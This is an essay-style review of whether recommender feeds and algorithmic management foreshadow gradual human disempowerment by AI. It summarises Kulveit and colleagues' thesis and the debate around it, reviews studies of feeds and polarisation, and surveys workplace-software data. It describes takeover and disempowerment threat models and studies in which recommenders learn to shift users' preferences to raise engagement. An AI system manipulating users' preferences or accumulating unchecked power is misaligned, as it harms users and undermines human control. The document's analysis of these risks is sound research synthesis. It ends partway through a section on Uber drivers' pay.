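# Are recommender algorithms and algorithmic management early signs of gradual human disempowerment?

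## What is being claimed about feeds and workplace software?

Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work and thinking they now do, until they can no longer win it back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the more familiar scenario in which an AI outwits its makers and quickly seizes control. In the gradual version, firms, governments and individuals each hand a little more to AI because they find it useful, and these decisions add up to a society that no longer depends on people and has less and less reason to look after them. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the same thesis at the International Conference on Machine Learning.

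The gradual disempowerment thesis is mostly about AI that can replace people across nearly the whole economy. But recommender algorithms and algorithmic management software already make many decisions about people, and some who accept the thesis cite them as evidence that it is coming true.

A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks what each user sees. TikTok, for example, records how long a viewer watches each clip and uses that to pick the next one. Many recommender systems are designed to increase engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, watch time and replies. Algorithmic management is the use of software to hire, assign, monitor, rate, pay, discipline or dismiss workers. A ride-hailing app, for example, offers drivers trips, sets fares, collects passengers' ratings and may block a driver's account if the ratings fall too low.

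### The argument in steps

Kulveit and colleagues base the argument on two reasons why large institutions serve people. The first, explicit alignment, is that people deliberately control institutions by voting and choosing what to buy. The second, implicit alignment, is that institutions need people. A state funded by taxes on wages does better when its citizens are healthy, educated and reasonably content, an army needs soldiers who will follow orders, and a firm needs staff who turn up. Implicit alignment works even when nobody in charge has any goodwill.

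AI then removes the need for human participation. The authors expect machines to become more competitive than people in labour, decision-making, art and even companionship. A government that draws most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has little financial reason to give its citizens a say. Explicit controls such as voting may formally remain, but they are no longer backed by the government's need for its citizens.

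"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people would let this happen because of competition, since those who keep people involved will lose ground to those who don't. David Krueger, one of the paper's six authors, later illustrated the point with a toy model. Two teams of humans and AIs, A and B, both start with the humans in charge. The humans in A ask their AI to make A as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The humans in B ask for the same thing, on condition that they stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives the week. Krueger predicted that A would survive and that its humans would no longer run it.

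Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who doubts the thesis, accepted the model's general structure but changed the numbers. Suppose A and B are AI companies, and B's starting position falls at random between three months behind A and three months ahead. If B can already build AI that faithfully serves its owners, keeping humans in control barely delays it, and it wins almost half the time. If B can't, it might spend a month on the problem with a 50% chance of solving it. B then stays ahead only if its head start was more than a month, which covers two of the six months in the range. Its chance of winning with humans in control is therefore 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, about a third of what it was. Greenblatt called this a serious problem, but he considered it a one-off setback from building trustworthy AI and so a poor fit for the word "gradual". Krueger expects the burden to recur, because checking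 that an AI is trustworthy will keep taking substantial resources and firms that skip the check will ship first.

The same question applies to feeds on a smaller scale. If a platform gives up some watch time to show people what they would want on reflection, the loss might occur once, with a redesign, or it might recur every quarter for as long as a rival refuses to do the same.

The last part of the argument is that a loss of human influence in one area can spread to others. People might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and so gain more economic power. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss could become permanent and might end in human extinction, because nobody would have a reason any longer to set aside the resources needed to keep people alive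 and well. They also argue that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough to prevent this.

### What the authors say about systems already in use

Kulveit and colleagues discuss present technology briefly and rather cautiously. They write that algorithms for product recommendation, trading and logistics have taken over a "small amount" of the choices that people used to make. They also write that recommendation algorithms have made content more addictive, that creators cater to the algorithms' quirks, and that firms may delegate hiring decisions.

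The remark about creators deserves more attention because it describes the people who make the culture adjusting to the software, whereas complaints about feeds usually concern the audience. A songwriter who moves the chorus forward so that listeners won't skip is still a human author, but one who writes partly to suit a ranking system.

The paper's chapters on the economy and culture don't discuss algorithmic management at length, so anyone who cites warehouse or delivery software as a sign of gradual disempowerment is extending the argument. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* makes a broader claim about the present than the paper does. It lists recommendation algorithms, AI accounts on social media, chatbot addiction, automated surveillance and military drones as a "mild preview" of a disempowered world, but acknowledges that in most places things may not be that bad yet.

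In October 2025 Douglas, one of the paper's authors, went further and began a monthly roundup of warning signs and hopeful ones, with a fourth instalment in January 2026. The first led with Diella, an AI system that Albania's government appointed as a minister and hopes to use in public procurement to reduce corruption. On feeds, Douglas wrote that developers were optimising harder for engagement and were about to combine AI with short-form video. Douglas also described a cycle in hiring, in which young applicants use ChatGPT to write applications, employers use automated filters to cut down the large number they receive, and the filters push applicants to send still more.

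Douglas drew a lesson from another news item, a plan by OpenAI and the investment firm a16z to put $100 million into lobbying. Douglas had often used AI lobbyists as an example of how economic power might turn into political power. But here people were doing the lobbying, for their own reasons, and Douglas now expects disempowerment to generally begin that way. The correction is sensible, but it makes the thesis harder to test, because people already used money to pursue their own interests in politics before AI. A collection of striking news items also can't show how common any of this is.

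### Three meanings of "early sign"

Calling a feed or a scheduling app a "preview" of human disempowerment is ambiguous. It could mean that disempowerment has already begun, that people have lost some influence to machines and that this loss is causing further loss. Showing this would require evidence that the influence has not gone to other people, such as the platform's owner, and that it is getting harder to take back.

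The claim could instead mean that the same mechanism is at work on a small scale. Software optimizes a measure such as watch time, firms that hold back lose ground to competitors, and users or workers are harmed. This can be true of TikTok even if TikTok never leads to anything worse.

Or the feed could be a test of whether society notices and corrects such problems. The evidence is then what regulators, companies and users do once they learn of a harm. A poor response would be a reason to worry about stronger AI, even if the feeds themselves did only modest damage.

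Workplace software fits the first meaning badly. A company that assigns trips by algorithm still needs drivers, just as a feed needs viewers, so neither removes the dependence on people, which is their main protection according to the argument. If anything, these systems weaken explicit control. An app can replace the supervisor a worker might have appealed to. A feed might change what its users want, and therefore what they choose. Krueger studied this possibility in earlier research on recommender incentives, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell has also warned about it.

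### Bureaucracies, corporations and their leaders

Early readers debated the paper on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites for AI safety research, and several of the authors replied. David Manheim agreed with the conclusion but thought the authors had missed a longer trend, in which people were already losing power to bureaucracies and corporations. The paper's account of implicit alignment implies that AI still adds something new, because those institutions need people to run them and AI could end that need.

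That answer gives a fairly clear test of whether an institution still depends on people. A ministry or a supermarket chain can treat people badly, but it stops working if enough of them leave. By that test, a platform that employs thousands of people and depends on the attention of billions is still like these older institutions.

Krueger wrote that the world is already full of corruption, coercion, inequality and failures to cooperate, and that AI will probably make them worse. Greenblatt objected that such failures waste resources and shift power among people but don't transfer it to anything non-human. Krueger replied that they do transfer power to bureaucracies and automated decision-making systems, and that people had to put up with stupid versions of such automated systems before AI. Krueger added, however, that the main point was that a world working this badly should not expect to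 handle AI well.

Both seem partly right, depending on whose power one looks at. A clerk who must refuse a benefit because a scoring program returned a low number has lost the power to decide. The minister who bought the program can still scrap it, so Greenblatt's point holds for the minister, at least while the minister is paying attention. The same difference exists between a warehouse supervisor and a senior executive.

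Krueger returned to the subject a year later in *Ten different ways of thinking about Gradual Disempowerment* (2026). A sympathetic commenter on the piece preferred to call many of these failures "human safety problems". The label affects the remedy, because someone who uses it will try to find out why people act unsafely and help them do better, whereas Krueger's framing directs attention to the systems around those people.

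Jan Kulveit questioned whether even the minister is in charge. On Kulveit's account, chief executives and prime ministers serve the logic of the organisation while trying not to harm its supposed beneficiaries too blatantly, pursuing their own interests and responding to outside pressure. They get money and status in exchange for serving what Kulveit called "the local god". A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* applied the idea to AI developers, saying they overestimate their control over what they are building.

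Greenblatt found this hard to reconcile with self-interest, because shareholders and board members want to keep their power, can vote, and will be able to ask an AI adviser whether a proposed change would reduce their control. Steve Byrnes, another researcher in the discussion, was less sure that good advice would help. He gave the example of Hugo Chávez, who could have consulted the best economists in the world about price controls in Venezuela but either didn't ask them or didn't follow their advice.

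Several critics think *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a real danger but predicts the wrong outcome. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, expects that even if wages disappear, a small fraction of people will own the capital and collect the income from it. That would concentrate power by transferring it from most people to a few, which resembles the common view of workplace software as a tool that employers control. Davidson guessed that scenarios in which everyone loses power, even though AI does what its developers intend, are about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The figure comes from what Davidson described as rough notes, written after a couple of days' reading, so it is best used to show where the disagreement lies.

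### Whether people can choose their way out

Fabien Roger, also an AI safety researcher, raised the objection most relevant to feeds, which is that people will still choose what culture they consume. He thought that if media began to obviously damage minds, people would probably notice before it was too late. He also thought better media technology should help every point of view about equally.

In reply to a parallel point of Roger's about politicians, Douglas said that "obviously bad" might not be enough of a warning, because politicians already leave harmful systems in place when their incentives favour doing so. On culture, Douglas was puzzled and asked why the ability to choose would help. Another commenter supplied the missing step by suggesting that if content gradually shifts people's views, their ability to recognise the shift may fade before the harm becomes obvious.

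Kulveit made a related argument in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Economists tend to take what consumers want as given, but people get many of their wants from culture, so whoever produces most of the culture influences demand. Kulveit's example was political discussion on X. Kulveit said that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence what Elon Musk thinks, even though the people running them have almost no economic power and Musk is more than ten million times richer. Davidson doubted that the example shows much, because Musk has remained exceptionally productive and influential, and people will own the AIs that produce future culture.

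Davidson's largest concession is that AI already exploits psychological weaknesses, with TikTok as the example. But Davidson expects a counter-pressure, because people will see that those exploited by such products do badly and lose status, while those who choose what is good for them do well. Davidson expects everyone else, including later generations, to copy the second group.

This could work for some harms, and it is part of why smoking declined. It depends on people seeing the difference, which is harder when nearly everyone uses the product, when the damage to each person is slight, or when success on the platform itself brings status. Davidson did not present the argument as conclusive. A reply in the same thread said that people already farm clickbait for money, and that companies that own AI will compete to supply the most effective clickbait they can.

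Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the opposing case, and the resulting scenario is much like a feed. In it, companies sell AI products that are subtly addictive and flatter people into using them more. The companies do less and less research into what users are losing, because the results would make them look bad. Davidson found this scenario coherent and more convincing than expected, but still unlikely on the scale the authors describe.

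Davidson argues that a slow process leaves time to understand and fix problems as they appear, with AI's help, so most of the work can wait. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, are similarly confident that people can keep control of it. A co-author of the paper replied under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the dynamics are "already at play", citing the race between AI developers. Feeds would be a fairer test of Davidson's view, because people have had years to notice their problems.

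### Continuing an old trend or breaking with it

Manheim's question about what is new came up again in a later exchange about kings. Kulveit had used the British monarchy to show how the nominal owners of an AI-run economy could keep their formal power but lose real control. Officials still collect customs in the king's name, as they did in the thirteenth century, but the king no longer has much say over the rates or the spending.

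One reader objected that kings did not lose their power so quietly. Charles I was executed after trying to rule against Parliament, and James II was deposed after trying again. After the American and French revolutions, the remaining kings had good reason to yield peacefully. On this reading, the history supports the older fear of violent takeover.

The same reader then offered a better parallel. Most of the best writers were commoners, the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, and some aristocrats sincerely came to believe that they should give up power. AI that produces the most engaging content might persuade people to give up power too. But the court tolerated Voltaire partly because equally witty flatterers were scarce, and AI would end that scarcity. Even if groups on the side of humans paid for only 1% of the AIs producing content, their material might be about as engaging as the rest,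 and people could choose the side they liked. This argument assumes that both kinds of content have a fair chance of reaching an audience, which on a platform depends on the ranking system and whoever sets its goals.

Others doubt that losing relative power is necessarily bad. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out that economic growth has often reduced the standing of particular groups, and that few people now regret the decline of the aristocracy in the industrial revolution. Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud has used the same case as a warning. The English aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but still mostly missed out on an enormous new source of wealth. Their decline causes little regret today because the gains went to other people, whereas Duvenaud is considering it from the aristocrats'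 position.

The worry about losing control to automation also has an older literature. Collins's *A gradual disempowerment reading list* includes a 1995 paper by Endsley and Kiris on the "out-of-the-loop" problem, the difficulty people have in taking over from an automated system they have only been watching. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* argues that society may already serve people less well than Kulveit and colleagues assume, in which case the feedback that ought to correct mistakes is already weak and dependence on AI could set in faster. If so, feeds and workplace software arrived in institutions that were already poor at responding to complaints, and the software may not be to blame for all of the resulting problems.

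The philosophy paper *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales) distinguishes several senses in which humanity could lose power. It concludes that AI could disempower humans in various ways, but that the most radical forms would require AI to hold an extremely strong kind of power. A video ranking system or a shift scheduler has nothing close to that power. If either disempowers people now, it does so in a milder sense, such as leaving a driver with nobody to argue with about a blocked account.

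## Do recommender feeds change what people want?

A preference shift occurs when a system meant to serve a user's wants changes those wants. If feeds cause such shifts, Roger's objection that people will still choose their own culture is much weaker.

### Three claims that it is already happening

Stuart Russell gave the best-known version of the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that an algorithm that maximises clicks can make people more predictable as well as find items they like. A predictable user will reliably click on the right item. Russell added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm could get more clicks by pushing users towards such views. The consequences he listed included the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

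Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, put the argument to a US Senate forum in milder terms. He wrote that feeds gradually modify people's preferences and personalities, making them more predictable consumers of content. He called this an early example of the King Midas problem, in which an AI system pursues the goal its designers gave it and the goal turns out to be wrong. On this view, feeds are an early sign because they show the same mechanism at a small scale. Russell described the algorithms as very simple and worried more about what intelligent systems would do with an equally bad goal.

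Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, calls social media humanity's "first contact" with AI. The Center released his talk on the subject, *The AI Dilemma*, in April 2023. *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma* (Carrigan, 2023) summarises his view that machines selected content in the first contact and will create it in the second. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris described the AI behind social media as "a narrow misaligned AI that went rogue". If Russell is right, "rogue" is the wrong word, because a ranking system that raises engagement is doing what its owners asked.

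The historian Yuval Noah Harari goes furthest, treating algorithms in *Nexus* (2024) as agents that make decisions. The study guide SuperSummary quotes the book's claim that power is now "shifting away from humans and toward something else". Harari's main example is Facebook in Myanmar before and during the mass violence of 2016 and 2017 against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In a passage reprinted by the Monday Morning Memo, he contrasts a Buddhist abbot who sheltered more than eight hundred Muslims with the preachers of hatred, and calls the algorithms "the kingmakers" between them. He writes that the algorithms could have recommended sermons on compassion or cooking classes, but "decided to spread hate-filled conspiracy theories".

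In *Meta in Myanmar, Part IV*, Kissane also blames Facebook's recommendation algorithms and its payments to publishers. But Kissane's list of causes includes hopelessly inadequate moderation and a large covert influence operation that Facebook's owner, Meta, allowed to continue. People ran that operation, and people decided how many moderators to hire. Chris Sidoti, a member of the United Nations mission that investigated the violence, later said the mission had no information about how the algorithms worked. Myanmar is good evidence that a feed can spread hatred with terrible results, but much weaker evidence about how much the ranking contributed or whether it gave people desires they didn't already have.

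### How changing a user could raise clicks

An invented example shows why an algorithm might change its users without anyone intending it. Suppose a feed can show one user either news or outrage. News gets 0.50 clicks in every session. Outrage gets 0.45 in each of the first two sessions. By then the user has developed a taste for it, so it gets 0.80 in each session from the third onwards.

| Sessions counted | Total clicks from news | Total clicks from outrage |
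|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 7.30 |

A system judged on clicks in one session picks news, while one judged on ten sessions picks outrage and so changes the user, even though its designers only lengthened the period over which it counts clicks. Three sessions are enough to reverse the choice. Outrage doesn't have to be certain to change the user. If it does so with probability *p*, its expected total over ten sessions is 4.5 + 2.8*p* clicks, which exceeds the total for news once *p* is above about 18%.

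Two other processes would look much the same from outside. If outrage got 0.55 clicks from the start, even the one-session system would choose it, and any change in the user would be a side effect. Or the user might watch more of a new channel because they now know it exists, with no change in their tastes. Any of these processes could lead someone to watch more extreme videos each month, and click records alone can't show which one did.

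Real platforms use both short and long horizons. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as replying or lingering for two minutes. This is close to the one-session system. But companies including YouTube and Meta have also worked on reinforcement learning for recommendations, which can train a system to maximise engagement over many steps.

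### Simulated users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning system begins to act on an incentive of this kind. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes its own future data, for example by changing its users. In the example above, the incentive to change the user is always present, but the one-session system does not detect it.

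The researchers first used a small game in which a program plays against its past self. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. A program trained only on the current round should always defect, and the standard version did. They then added an outer loop that trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. The reward stayed the same, yet in large groups the programs often learned to cooperate, giving up points now for more later. Another common learning method produced cooperation in three of five runs without the outer loop. Rewarding a system only for immediate results evidently does not reliably prevent it from learning to pursue later gains.

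Next they simulated a news recommender. Each time it showed a topic, the user's interest in that topic grew, and users became more or less loyal depending on whether they liked the top article. With an outer loop, the recommender's predictions improved faster, users' interests drifted further, and the mix of users changed faster. The audience typically collapsed into a single type of user after a few hundred steps. A recommender can therefore become more accurate by changing its users' tastes or by driving away the users it predicts badly, and driving users away doesn't change anyone's preferences. The researchers tried to fix this by moving the programs between environments so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the game but failed in the recommender.

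Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so their result concerns what training does when drift is already possible. Platforms have something like the outer loop. Milli and colleagues note that companies test ranking algorithms against one another and keep the ones that retain users. A test lasting several weeks could favour an algorithm that changes people, even if that algorithm was trained only to predict the next click.

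*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues including Russell (2022), proposed a way to detect before release how a new algorithm would change what users want. A platform would train a model on past recommendations and choices, use it to infer users' preferences at each point, and simulate how those preferences would change under the new algorithm. It would then penalize the algorithm for moving preferences away from either the users' original ones or those they would have developed on a feed of random items.

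In the simulation, an algorithm trained over a long horizon pushed users toward the same narrow range of tastes, and a short-horizon algorithm did so less strongly. The long-horizon algorithm scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for the short-horizon one. When the researchers valued the same content by the users' original preferences, the long-horizon algorithm scored −0.08 and the short-horizon one scored 1.99. The long-horizon algorithm's users were therefore engaging with content that would have been worth almost nothing to them at the start.

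Adding the penalty raised the score on original preferences to 6.21 and cut engagement by about 30%, to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it leaves the penalised system with less engagement than the ordinary short-horizon one. A company whose competitors didn't adopt the penalty might find that hard to accept. The random feed is also a debatable benchmark, since few people would regard what they came to like on it as their natural taste.

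The simulated users followed rules from an economic model, and the researchers chose a setting in which manipulation would benefit the recommender. They wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". In the Senate statement the following year, Russell listed this kind of manipulation among risks that researchers had "studied extensively", but he included no measurement of it.

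### What real feeds show people

For their audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Each person then rated both sets, mixed together in random order.

The algorithm's selection was angrier than the comparison feed by 0.47 standard deviations, a medium-sized difference by the usual convention. It was also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. The comparison feed came from accounts the users had chosen to follow, so those choices can't explain the gap.

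The study also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. They rated the algorithm's tweets very slightly higher overall (0.06) but its political tweets lower (−0.18). Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. So the algorithm held people's attention partly with political tweets they would rather not have seen. This served users badly, but it fits poorly with the idea that the feed had changed what they wanted, because if they had learned to want angry political tweets, more of them should have said so.

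The evidence for filter bubbles, in which a feed shows people only what they already agree with, is weaker than the term's popularity suggests. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies of Google's search engine and YouTube found little sign of them. Milli and colleagues similarly note that, after YouTube was said to lead viewers down "rabbit holes" to extremism, later studies found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

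In Gauthier and colleagues' data from X (formerly Twitter), the algorithm even made feeds slightly more politically mixed for one group, Democrats. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content in their chronological feeds and 9.3% in their algorithmic ones, though they still saw mostly their own side. But the algorithm did favour activists from the user's own side, both for Democrats and for everyone else.

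### Feelings

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hostile posts affect how people feel about the other party. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A browser extension reordered each participant's X feed as it loaded, without X's cooperation. A language model scored political posts on eight features, such as partisan hostility and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged those with at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what people saw.

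The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the first three days as a baseline. In one group of 727 people, the extension moved flagged posts lower in the feed for some participants and left the feed unchanged for the rest. In another group of 529, it added flagged posts to only some participants' feeds.

 The comparison in each case was between people with altered feeds and people with ordinary ones.

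The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer flagged posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder. The margins of error are wide, with the first estimate ranging from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Seeing fewer flagged posts also lowered anger by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by nearly 4 while people were using the feed, but these emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey.

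Piccardi and colleagues equate the change in warmth with about three years of the rise in partisan hostility in the United States. Nobody surveyed the participants again weeks later, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasted. The experiment also didn't compare X's algorithm with having no algorithm. It shows that a change in ranking can alter feelings, and most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X.

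### Political attitudes

During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content. Surveys taken between two weeks and three months after the switch found no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. Related experiments that reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts also found no effect on attitudes.

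Researchers have since disputed how much this proves. Some worry about studies that depend on a platform's cooperation, and a platform can change its algorithm during an experiment without telling the researchers. Gauthier and colleagues pointed out that turning an algorithm off reveals its influence only if that influence fades, so a lasting effect could produce the same null result as no effect.

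They therefore tested both directions on X in 2023, again without the company's help. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. The algorithm made a difference among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed beforehand. Those who switched to it were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. On an index of all the policy and news questions, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Their party loyalty and hostility to the other party didn't change.

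Turning the algorithm off changed none of these attitudes among the larger group who had already been using it. Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the difference. About 12% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so turning the algorithm off doesn't remove them.

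Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a preference shift. People's policy priorities changed, and so did their choices about whom to follow. But the researchers measured the newly exposed users while they were still using the algorithm, and the evidence for persistence comes from a different group, who had used the algorithm before the study began. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't observe, such as a stronger wish for control.

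The result doesn't confirm Russell's explanation either. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations, but nobody tested whether users had become more predictable or whether their new opinions made them click more. A reader's opinions might shift in a similar way after changing newspapers, without the newspaper gaining anything from the shift.

### Effects that a short experiment would miss

Each of these experiments changed the feeds of only a tiny share of a platform's users. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, writers learn to produce more of them, and those posts then reach people on chronological feeds too. Both groups in the experiment would see the extra anger, so comparing them would not measure its effect. Kulveit and colleagues pointed out this same adjustment by creators. Its effect might be larger than the algorithm's direct effect on readers.

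The accounts people follow present a similar problem, which builds up over years. Milli and colleagues used these accounts as a measure of deliberate choice, but they acknowledge that the algorithm had probably helped people find some of them. An experiment that starts after ten years of algorithmic feeds has no comparison group of users unaffected by those feeds.

The effects could also shrink over time. A person who feels two degrees colder towards the other party after a week may feel the same as before a month later, and repeated exposure may matter less as people get used to it. Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether have had mixed results. Leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Leaving it during the 2020 election reduced reported net votes for Trump, but the reduction fell short of the researchers' own threshold for significance. People who leave a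 platform lose friends, news and advertising there along with the algorithm, so these experiments can't separate the effects of each.

### Ranking by something other than engagement

Some AI safety researchers treat recommenders as a practice case for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* proposes training recommenders on better human feedback, giving users easier ways to express detailed preferences, and increasing companies' incentives to use both. According to the essay, almost nobody uses the existing settings because they take too much work.

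Removing the algorithm is not much of an alternative. The researcher Luke Thorburn told Computing that any way to choose content for a large platform will be algorithmic, and that many people prefer engagement-based feeds to chronological ones in some contexts. The practical problem is choosing what to rank by. In 2024, Tom Cunningham, Jonathan Stray and colleagues reviewed the use of signals other than engagement. These include users' answers to surveys, whether users return to the platform later, and ratings of a post's effect on society. Platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, which is one reason clicks still dominate.

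Milli and colleagues tested the survey approach on the tweets they had collected, reordering each user's twenty or so by which ones the user said they wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Giving people what they say they want may therefore narrow a political feed more than giving them what they click on. The researchers got a better result by ranking the less hostile tweet higher when a user rated two equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without adding more from the user's own side, but they tested it only on feeds reconstructed from about twenty tweets per person.

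Piccardi and colleagues' experiment was also a live trial of ranking posts by their social effect. Moving hostile posts down the feed made people warmer towards their opponents, with no statistically significant loss of engagement. People liked 4.15% of posts with the altered feed and 4.96% without it, and reposted 0.46% against 0.74%. With 727 people, the study was too small to show whether those differences were due to chance. A platform with hundreds of millions of users could find out, and a real drop of a sixth in likes would give it a strong commercial reason to leave the hostile posts where they were.

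## Does the power go to the software or to the firms that use it?

Workplace software affects people more directly than a feed does, because it gives orders and can cut off someone's income. When it leaves workers with less control, their employer may have gained the control they lost, which would be power concentration, a transfer from many people to a few. But the employer may also have become unable to do without the software, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

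### A shift on a ride-hailing app

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research on how employers use software to control workers and sorts the methods into six mechanisms: recommending, restricting, recording, rating, replacing and rewarding. An Uber driver can encounter all six in one shift. Most of the details below come from studies of the 2010s, and Uber has since changed some of them.

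The app recommends another district to the driver by notifying them that demand and fares are about to rise there. The driver can ignore this advice, and may regret following it, because researchers found these price surges erratic.

A job offer then appears, and the driver has a few seconds to accept it. In the version of the app that Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark described in 2016, drivers couldn't see the destination until they had accepted, so they couldn't judge whether the trip was worth taking. Withholding information like this is restricting. Software also sets the pay, which the driver can only accept or refuse.

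During the trip, the phone records the driver's location, braking and acceleration, while Uber counts refused and cancelled jobs. The app may queue the next passenger before the current one gets out. Afterwards, the passenger rates the driver. A driver who complies is rewarded with more work and better pay. Under what Kellogg and colleagues call "replacing", a driver whose average rating or acceptance rate falls too low may lose the account, and other drivers are already waiting to take the work.

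A human supervisor could do most of these things too, but a worker can argue with a supervisor and sometimes win an exception. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes a London driver who challenged Uber over their share of a fare. Uber replied that the driver had seen the price and accepted it, then closed the discussion. Another driver described wondering, after refusing several jobs in a row, "Is the system trying to ignore me?" Even if Uber doesn't penalise refusals, a driver who suspects it does has a reason to accept the next bad offer.

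### How common it is

Ride-hailing drivers are a small part of the workforce, so it matters how far these methods have spread to ordinary jobs. Estimates range from 2% to 90%, largely because surveys count different things.

The highest figures come from the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, which reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. European surveys of workers give much lower figures. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) uses the European Working Conditions Survey 2024, which included over 36,600 face-to-face interviews in 35 countries, though the figures below cover only employees in the EU. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses the Centre's own survey, which had 70,316 respondents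 according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*.

| Survey | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Firms that provide at least one of 15 kinds of tool, as reported by their managers | 90% in the United States; 79% on average in France, Germany, Italy and Spain; 40% in Japan |
| Eurofound | EU employees who say a computer program does the task | 19% for monitoring performance, 18% for allocating tasks, 10% for setting hours |
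| Joint Research Centre | EU workers whose schedules or tasks a system allocates automatically | 24% for schedules, 21% for tasks |
| Joint Research Centre, strictest category | EU workers under all the main types of both digital monitoring and algorithmic management | 2% |

The OECD's definition includes tools that only collect data about workers. A firm of a thousand people that uses software to log the hours of twenty of them would count as an adopter, even if the other 980 never encounter it. The Joint Research Centre treats monitoring separately from algorithmic management and finds it more common; 37% of EU workers have their hours tracked automatically. The two European surveys still give different figures for the share of workers whose hours are set by software (10% and 24%), probably because they word the question differently.

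Firms are more hesitant about the harsher uses. Across the OECD's six countries, 14% of managers said their firm used software to sanction poor performance, while 23% said it used software to reward good performance. The United States stands out for how many firms monitor workers' conversations and messages. The share there is 55%, compared with 6% in the European countries, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) by TUAC, the body that represents trade unions at the OECD.

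Eurofound also found that employees managed by software report heavier demands and more strain. Performance monitoring had the strongest link with exhaustion and with conflict between work and family. Automated scheduling seemed to help slightly in jobs that were already strained. The survey covered a single point in time, so it can't show whether the software caused the strain or employers install it where work is already intense.

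### What happened to Uber drivers' pay

Binns and colleagues studied the same kind of work before and after a software change. Uber used to charge British passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed share, most recently 25%. It introduced "dynamic pricing" in London in February 2023 and had extended it to the whole country by that summer. Software now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for every trip, based on the place, the time, the chance that either person will cancel, and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Uber also stopped showing drivers what each passenger had paid and barred them from asking.

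The researchers got the figures through data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, to gather the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

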